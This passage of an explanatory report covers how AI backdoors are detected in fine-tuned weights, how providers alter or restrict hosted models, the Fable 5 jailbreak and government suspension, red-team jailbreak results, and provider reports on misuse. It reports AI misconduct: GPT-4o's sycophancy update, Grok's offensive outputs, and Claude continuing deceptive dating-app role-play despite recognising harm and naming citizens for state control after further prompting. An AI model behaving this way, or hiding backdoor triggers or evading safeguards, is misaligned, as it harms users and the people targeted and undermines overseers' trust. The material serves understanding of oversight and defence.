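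Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the version it came from. Khilar measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares this with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

*z* = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Without this comparison, the ranking mostly reflects the base model, and rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. With the comparison, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". But in Khilar's simulation, an attacker who knew the method could hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

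In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights of a 270-million-weight model. Some fine-tuned versions had a backdoor that made them write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 clean ones. At these rates, if one version in 100 had a backdoor, checking 10,000 versions would produce about 85 correct alarms and 217 false ones. The reviewing model missed all 48 backdoors added through LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. When it instead read a comparison of the model's predictions on six example tasks before and after fine-tuning, it found 46 of the first 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 added through LoRA.

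Khilar's and Bulut's methods both need a base model that the inspector trusts. They suit a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model it already knows. They are little help to someone who suspects the original developer, because there is no clean earlier version to compare with.

Size is another difficulty. The largest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned had 14 billion weights, while GLM-5.2 has more than 50 times as many. Reese and colleagues report that analyzing weights alone works much less well on large models, and they call the security of large language models an unsolved challenge. They also found that models can develop triggers by accident when they learn false shortcuts from their data, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a trigger completely without damaging the model.

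### What open weights settle

People who run their own copy of a model with public weights can confirm which model is answering by checking its hash against one from a source they trust. They can also tell whether the model has changed, because they can check the hash again and they control the prompt and software. For customers of a third-party host, comparing the hosted model with a trusted copy can help them check both, but the host could still alter the model or swap some of the answers.

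Users cannot be sure that a model behaves safely, whether it is hosted or open-weight. Public weights let independent groups test the same file, dispute each other's results and use scanners that do not work through an API. This makes faults and simple backdoors easier to find, but a clean scan cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

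## How do providers change or restrict a hosted model after release?

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can change the model or the software around it for all customers at once. The provider can also limit who may use them.

### Changing the answers

The quickest way for a provider to change a hosted model is to edit its system prompt. The prompt is text, so the provider doesn't have to train anything, and the new version, including any mistakes in it, can apply from the next request. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that someone got around xAI's review process and changed this bot's prompt early on May 14, 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide"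 in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. xAI explained the change only after users had noticed the replies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to tighten its reviews.

In July, an update to code outside Grok's prompt accidentally restored some old instructions, so a review of prompt edits would not necessarily have caught the fault. The instructions included matching the tone of the post Grok was answering and not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, apologised a few days later and published the new prompt.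 It soon edited the prompt of its Grok 4 model too, because the model was searching for Musk's views when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) noted that xAI posted that change on GitHub.

Changing the weights takes longer, unless the provider can go back to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and then reversed it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates a model by training it on examples of good answers, then having it write responses and rewarding the better ones. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought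 the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes.

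A provider can also retrain a safety classifier without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's August 2026 update to the Fable 5 biology classifier took several weeks. The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules for telling permitted requests from restricted ones, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Anthropic announced the change.

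A safeguard that users can see may take longer to build than an invisible one. Anthropic's invisible safeguard against requests about frontier AI development could weaken answers by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). In a later statement, also quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust before release because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. The company nonetheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" when it gave up the invisible version.

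A provider can reroute a single request if another model is available to answer it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it began sending traffic that looked like possible hacking to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that notices to users lagged behind the rerouting. API customers could find the responding model's name in their logs, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool showed a message. ChatGPT users also complained about the rerouting of emotional conversations, which they could not turn off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* says it was not particularly clear when a switch had happened.

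### Limiting features and users

Providers sometimes remove a feature that people are misusing. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Some customers had used this feature to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The restriction took effect for new accounts the day Anthropic announced it in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Existing accounts keep the feature until Anthropic releases later models, which gives customers time to adapt their software.

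Identity checks let a provider restrict an ability for most people without withdrawing it from everyone. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals can verify their identity and businesses can request access for a team. OpenAI says that its models refuse fewer requests from approved defenders of computer systems to analyse malicious software or look for vulnerabilities, while safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords. Approval covers a particular person or organisation, project, model and product. The same model name can lead to different models depending on what OpenAI has approved, which makes it even harder to know which model a name refers to.

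Applicants know about these tiers because they have to ask for access, but they may wait a long time to get it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that some biomedical researchers could join a programme with looser biology safeguards "in the coming weeks". By the time it launched Fable 5.1 after the summer, it had enrolled the first participants but had not yet opened the programme to scientists more widely.

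Providers also choose where to offer a model. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government, and it stated this limit in the launch announcement. Providers can estimate a customer's location from an internet address or billing details, but location doesn't establish nationality, and resellers help people get around location restrictions.

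Providers can ban or suspend accounts almost immediately, and users find out when their requests stop working. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the process for API models with strong hacking abilities. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". A business that gives each of its users a separate identifier may lose access for only one of them, after warnings and a human review. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe permanent bans in their threat reports.

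Bans are less effective against people who can open new accounts. Anthropic says large distillation operations often use thousands of fake accounts. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. This included traffic from business customers who would otherwise have had stricter privacy terms.

Finally, a provider can retire a model or stop offering it in an app. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded GPT-4o back, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The provider sets the retirement date and can give months of notice or none.

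| Change | How quickly it can take effect | Whether users find out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | From the next request | Only if the provider publishes the prompt or the answers visibly change |
| Replace the model | About a day to restore GPT-4o's earlier version; longer to train a new one | Not always, if the name stays the same |
| Retrain a classifier | Weeks | Usually through an announcement or a notice on blocked requests |
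| Reroute a request | Immediately | Through a notice, label or log, if the product has one |
| Remove a feature | Immediately, or in stages | Yes, at the latest when their software stops working |
| Require identity checks | Immediately for those who lose access; approval takes longer | Yes |
| Block a region | Immediately, if the provider can establish location | Yes |
| Suspend an account | Immediately | Yes |
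| Retire a model | On a date the provider chooses | Yes |

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to use the least selective of these controls. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to advanced models to help them secure their software.

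Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

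On Friday, June 12, officials contacted Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national in the United States or abroad could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

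Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone within hours. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the jailbreak had caused alarm about national security. The official said the models needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

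Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. One accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The article also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

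Anthropic disputes almost all of this. People close to the company said it never refused to fix anything and that the government had approved the release after testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company says the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known.

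To show that the jailbreak had revealed little, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, people could already get the information in the Amazon report from an open-weight model, so that part of the jailbreak added almost no risk and withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep the information from anyone.

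Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and the test covered only what was in the report, so it cannot rule out officials' claim that the same technique would have unlocked more dangerous abilities. The government did not publish evidence for that claim. One cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward offensive purposes. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

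The government may also have had political motives. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Anthropic itself had described the abilities behind Fable 5 as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so officials had some reason to take a breach of those safeguards seriously.

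### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement is about how much a jailbreak has to achieve before it matters. A safety classifier cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones because it processes only their text, and a programmer defending a company's software may ask the same question as a criminal planning to attack it.

Suppose 10,000 people ask about computer security, and ten of them intend harm. A classifier that blocks only the requests it rates as likely to be harmful might stop eight of the ten, along with 100 harmless requests. If it also blocks requests with even a small chance of being harmful, it might stop all ten, along with 1,500 harmless requests. The extra harmless requests fall into what Anthropic calls a safety margin, where the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

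The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only slightly evades the classifier may unlock only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's, and it classed the Amazon technique as minor.

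That classification is debatable. Anthropic's own explanation gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which could serve attack or defence, and the Amazon researchers had also obtained exploit code. The main evidence for calling the jailbreak minor is therefore the test with weaker models, not the type of request.

AI companies had no agreed way to settle such a dispute. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Going by Anthropic's account, the workaround would score low on the first two criteria. Officials who believed that it opened the model's full hacking abilities would have scored it high on both.

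### The return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day. Its return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was due to follow.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, because Anthropic again preferred blocking too much to blocking too little. The company said government testers at CAISI had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

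The fix was narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, because the classifier only intercepts the request. It adds that a filter tuned to one known technique does not stop undiscovered ones. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so sending the blocked requests to it may have done little to keep this information from an attacker.

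It is also unclear how much the classifier influenced the government's decision. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Anthropic later narrowed the margin by allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Within months, it was therefore permitting much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain. Together with other improvements, the change cut interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60% per session in Claude Code.

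### Speed, precision and control

Anthropic could switch off two models worldwide in an evening, but it took 19 days to restore one of them, Fable 5. A provider can turn off a model before anyone agrees on what is wrong with it. To restore Fable 5, Anthropic had to investigate the reported problem, train and test a classifier, and satisfy the government.

The suspension was also far broader than the government's order, which restricted only foreign nationals. American customers lost access too, because Anthropic's accounts did not record users' nationality. More identity checks would have allowed a narrower suspension, but with some loss of privacy for users. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations first because it was already vetting the organisations that used the model.

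Anthropic controlled access to the model, but the government decided when to restrict it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the letter had not needed a review by other departments, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release. The bureau's legal power to restrict access this way is uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and that this was the first time the government had used them to control access to an AI model. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide.

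The order did not affect open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2. While Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2 had the best score of any available model on a test of tasks that would take weeks.

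## How well do hosted safeguards prevent misuse?

To prevent misuse, a provider has to refuse harmful requests, detect harmful activity that gets past the refusals, and keep banned users from coming back. The easier it is to get around the refusals, the more the provider depends on detecting misuse and closing accounts. Closing an account achieves little if the user can quickly open another.

### Refusing harmful requests

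The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, safeguards are improving. For certain kinds of malicious request, the team found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the team once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours several model generations later. The team still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

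Several hours of expert work will put off most casual users, but not a well-funded group. Someone who has found a universal jailbreak can also keep using it, or share it, until the provider discovers and fixes the weakness.

A single model can also be better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the red team's leader, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker credited improvements in protection to companies' investment in particular areas, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to the models' growing abilities. A company that has protected its model well against biological misuse may therefore have done much less to prevent fraud.

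More recent results fit this pattern. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the lab's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Another system, unnamed for safety reasons, eventually gave step-by-step instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. Fable 5 withstood more than 1,000 hours of paid testing before its launch, but the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. These results are hard to compare because the testers differed in skill and looked for different things.

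A classifier could resist every attack by blocking everything, so a measure of its robustness is of little use without a measure of how many harmless requests it blocks. Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the classifiers wrongly diverted requests in an even smaller share of sessions. In biology, however, most of the diversions were probably mistakes. A retrained classifier cut biology diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If it catches as many harmful requests as the old one, most of the earlier diversions involved requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

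Tests before a launch can't show how safeguards perform against people with a real goal and months to pursue it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons development, biological research and distillation.

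Claude refused most reliably when a request was openly malicious. It refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units linked to Iran's security agencies, but it helped them build many of their surveillance tools.

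Claude's refusals did not always prevent misuse. Claude initially declined to write a report for a Chinese operation that monitored potential protesters, but after further prompting produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for official control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions. An operator working for Russian interests in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led to security action against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

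Other harms are very hard to detect from a single conversation. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, and the apps told customers that everyone they met was human. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still continued.

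A determined attacker can also succeed even when safeguards very rarely fail. One AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find ways to extract its reasoning for distillation. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the laboratory used those in a larger campaign. Even if only one request in 1,000 had worked, the laboratory would have had about 12 to choose from.

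### Where the biology classifiers stop

Biology has the strongest safeguards, and Anthropic describes five cases that show what they cover. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators found that it had blocked every related exchange. Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models limited this researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help.

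In the other three cases, the classifiers allowed the work. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The classifiers also did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons, and these projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

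A better classifier would not fully solve this problem, because the text of a request in biology or computer security may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for approved users. Much of the protection then depends on checking users' identities rather than on the classifier.

### Why Fable hardly appears

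Only one operation in the report, a distillation case, used Fable or Mythos. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic says the safeguards degraded the attempts until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker.

The absence of other cases is weaker evidence. Because of its June launch and suspension, Fable 5 was available to the public for only about a quarter of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos was never open to the public. The attackers also accomplished a great deal with older models and may have had little reason to switch. Any misuse of Fable that Anthropic didn't notice would also be missing from the report.

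### Detecting misuse in progress

A model or classifier refuses a request based on one conversation, while investigators can look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. Anthropic uses both automated detection and a team of investigators. This can expose an operation early, because people use Claude to plan campaigns and write software long before anything reaches the public. A social network usually finds a propaganda campaign only after the posts are circulating.

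Anthropic caught some operations early. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had infiltrated private groups or compromised devices. In another case, a French advertising agency was running about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but hardly anyone seemed to be reading them, so Anthropic also describes this as an early disruption.

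Propaganda of this kind often fails without anyone's intervention, so the operations' small audiences do not prove that the bans kept them small. The operations in the report with the widest genuine reach were backed by state media, such as one in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily on FM radio.

Cyberattacks leave a provider much less time to intervene. Anthropic describes several people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one attack, they used a single stolen token (here a digital pass to a computer system) to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In others, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached the data of about 200 organisations by breaking into one software company. Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards, but to prevent the thefts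 it would have had to recognise the attacks within hours.

A suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took mail from at least eight organisations and stole a database of more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Its software checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware if they had. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but again only after it had found victims.

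Anthropic gives no average for how long such operations last before it notices them. Some cases do include a period during which the operators are known to have used Claude:

| Operation | Known period of use | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About three weeks on one stolen key | Further attacks, including a break-in at a French retail chain |
| French-speaking hacktivist | A month on stolen keys | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
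| Dating app studio | At least two weeks | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |
| Bird flu researcher | Several weeks | Thousands of messages about planning and analysing experiments |
| Reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application | A few days | Tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen customers |
| Distillation campaign attributed to Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million exchanges |

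These periods suggest that Anthropic often takes weeks to detect misuse, while the worst attacks take hours. The full time from the first misuse to the ban may have been longer. Late detection can still limit the number of victims, because a banned operator can't keep using the same account.

A ban also can't undo what someone has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on the service's own computers with a locally installed model, so closing the account stopped the consultant's work on the software but not the surveillance. In Yemen, a group that used Claude to develop guidance software had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

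Anthropic learned of two of the nine propaganda operations in the report through tips, one from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently not detected either operation before then, which suggests that providers catch more misuse when they share what they find.

### What other companies report

OpenAI's recent reports each cover fewer cases and concentrate on propaganda and fraud. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre employed local people who seem not to have known whom they were working for, and who appear to have written much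 of its published material without AI. Losing ChatGPT may inconvenience such operators, but it doesn't take away their staff or website.

About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a think tank whose website was full of copied academic work. The audience appears to have been small, as in most of Anthropic's propaganda cases.

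Google has a wider view of cyberattacks because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, reports that attackers are moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. According to CyberInsider, Google's previous report, in September, described a criminal who used such a system to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

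Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers computer security broadly, with AI as one part, for the year to June 2026. It describes a security cycle that has shrunk from days to minutes. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell security products or AI models, so they have some interest in making attacks sound fast. Still, their accounts draw on different evidence and agree that attackers are moving faster, which makes slow detection a growing problem.

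### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Anyone who has the code can send requests as that customer. A thief can use the model for free or sell the key, and the provider will attribute the resulting requests to the key's owner. Checking the owner's identity does not prevent this, because the owner is a genuine customer.

The two longest-running cyberattacks in the table above relied on stolen keys. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. Customers often expose keys by accident, for instance in published code. The hacktivist found several keys and alternated between them, which mixed the malicious requests with the key owners' normal traffic.

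People are still buying stolen access to AI models. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. The increase could partly reflect better enforcement, if bans have made working accounts scarcer, or it could mean that more criminals want AI.

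### False accounts and resellers

Banned users can also return under new names. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

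The people who wrote the chikungunya grant application used a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform further through ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

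The platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the content of requests. Many businesses have good reasons to want this, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' records. But it leaves investigators with little to examine if a customer passes access on to someone else. Anthropic now argues that providing advanced biology capabilities safely requires storing at least some data.

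Resellers like these also supply the wider market that includes the shadow APIs, some of which failed fingerprint checks in 2025. In a worse case, Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' login details to sell to other resellers.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek served Claude under their own models' names. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, mostly to Opus, and showed its customers the answers. It says DeepSeek did the same with requests from certain users of coding tools, and that both companies also used such exchanges to collect training data. Anthropic competes with them and has published only its own account. If that account is correct, an auditor who used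 Moonshot's official service as the reference for Kimi could have been comparing other hosts with Claude. Moonshot has published weights for Kimi models, so testing the service against a downloaded copy could have exposed the substitution.

Unauthorised use of a model is easier to prevent when few people have access to it. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker stole production keys from at least one company but never gained access to the model, despite trying more than a dozen routes. Anthropic has also seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted organisations. Strict limits on access seem to have worked so far, although they also exclude nearly everyone with a legitimate use for the models.

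### Moving to another model

A ban applies to only one company's service. After the biology platform returned, it used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and its developer added a test to make sure those requests never reached Claude. As a result, its customers avoided refusals and Anthropic could not see their most sensitive requests.

Many operators use several models from the start. The dating app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. A Chinese researcher who developed software for suppressing air defences used both Claude and a private model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

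OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that came back after a ban and had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI sometimes tries to prevent such returns. When it banned the accounts of scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to lure in victims*. That makes it harder for the scammers to return to ChatGPT, but they can still try its competitors.

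### How much misuse goes unseen

These reports show that providers detect and stop some serious misuse, but not what share of it they stop. A company that caught 20 operations out of 25 could publish much the same report as one that caught 20 out of 2,000, because neither knows how many it missed. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical of misuse.

Anthropic has published one larger count, in a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure doesn't cover all misuse, and accounts are a poor measure of how many people or operations are involved. Alibaba's first pool alone contained about six times as many accounts. If next year's figure is higher, attacks may have increased, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

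A systematic search gives a better idea of what is normal. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The search could only include accounts that Anthropic had already linked to those institutions.

Providers have their own interests in what they publish. A report full of disrupted operations makes a company look vigilant, and Anthropic's accusations of distillation concern its competitors. But the same report also includes details that make the company look less effective: refusals that failed, a banned operator who returned within days and a surveillance system that is still running. Outsiders can't read the conversations behind the cases, but they have corroborated parts of a few. Journalists at Forbidden Stories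 described a similar product from the same surveillance vendor in 2023, and in July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of how the suspected Russian spies attacked hotel guests.

No comparable reports exist for models that people run on their own computers, because no provider sees the requests. Anthropic knows about the private models in Mali and China only because their owners also used Claude. Investigators who start from the victims can find some of this misuse. Google reports on the misuse of other companies' tools as well as its own Gemini, and Mandiant's investigations can find traces of a model regardless of who ran it. But most victims never call Mandiant, and an attacker's computer may leave no sign of which model wrote the code. Hosted models will therefore have a longer list of known abuses even if people misuse downloaded ones just as often.

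## What control over misuse remains once the weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still screen requests, ban accounts and fix faults on its own service, but not on copies that other people run. Its only control over misuse of those copies comes from how it trained the model, and from when, to whom and on what terms it released the weights.

| Control | What the developer can still do about downloaded copies |
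|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nothing directly; it may hear of misuse from victims, investigators or hosts |
| Safety classifiers | Publish one alongside the weights, which users can leave off |
| Bans | Forbid some uses in the licence, and sue offenders it can identify |
| Updates | Publish a corrected version, which users can ignore |
| Withdrawal | Stop offering the download, which does not affect existing copies |

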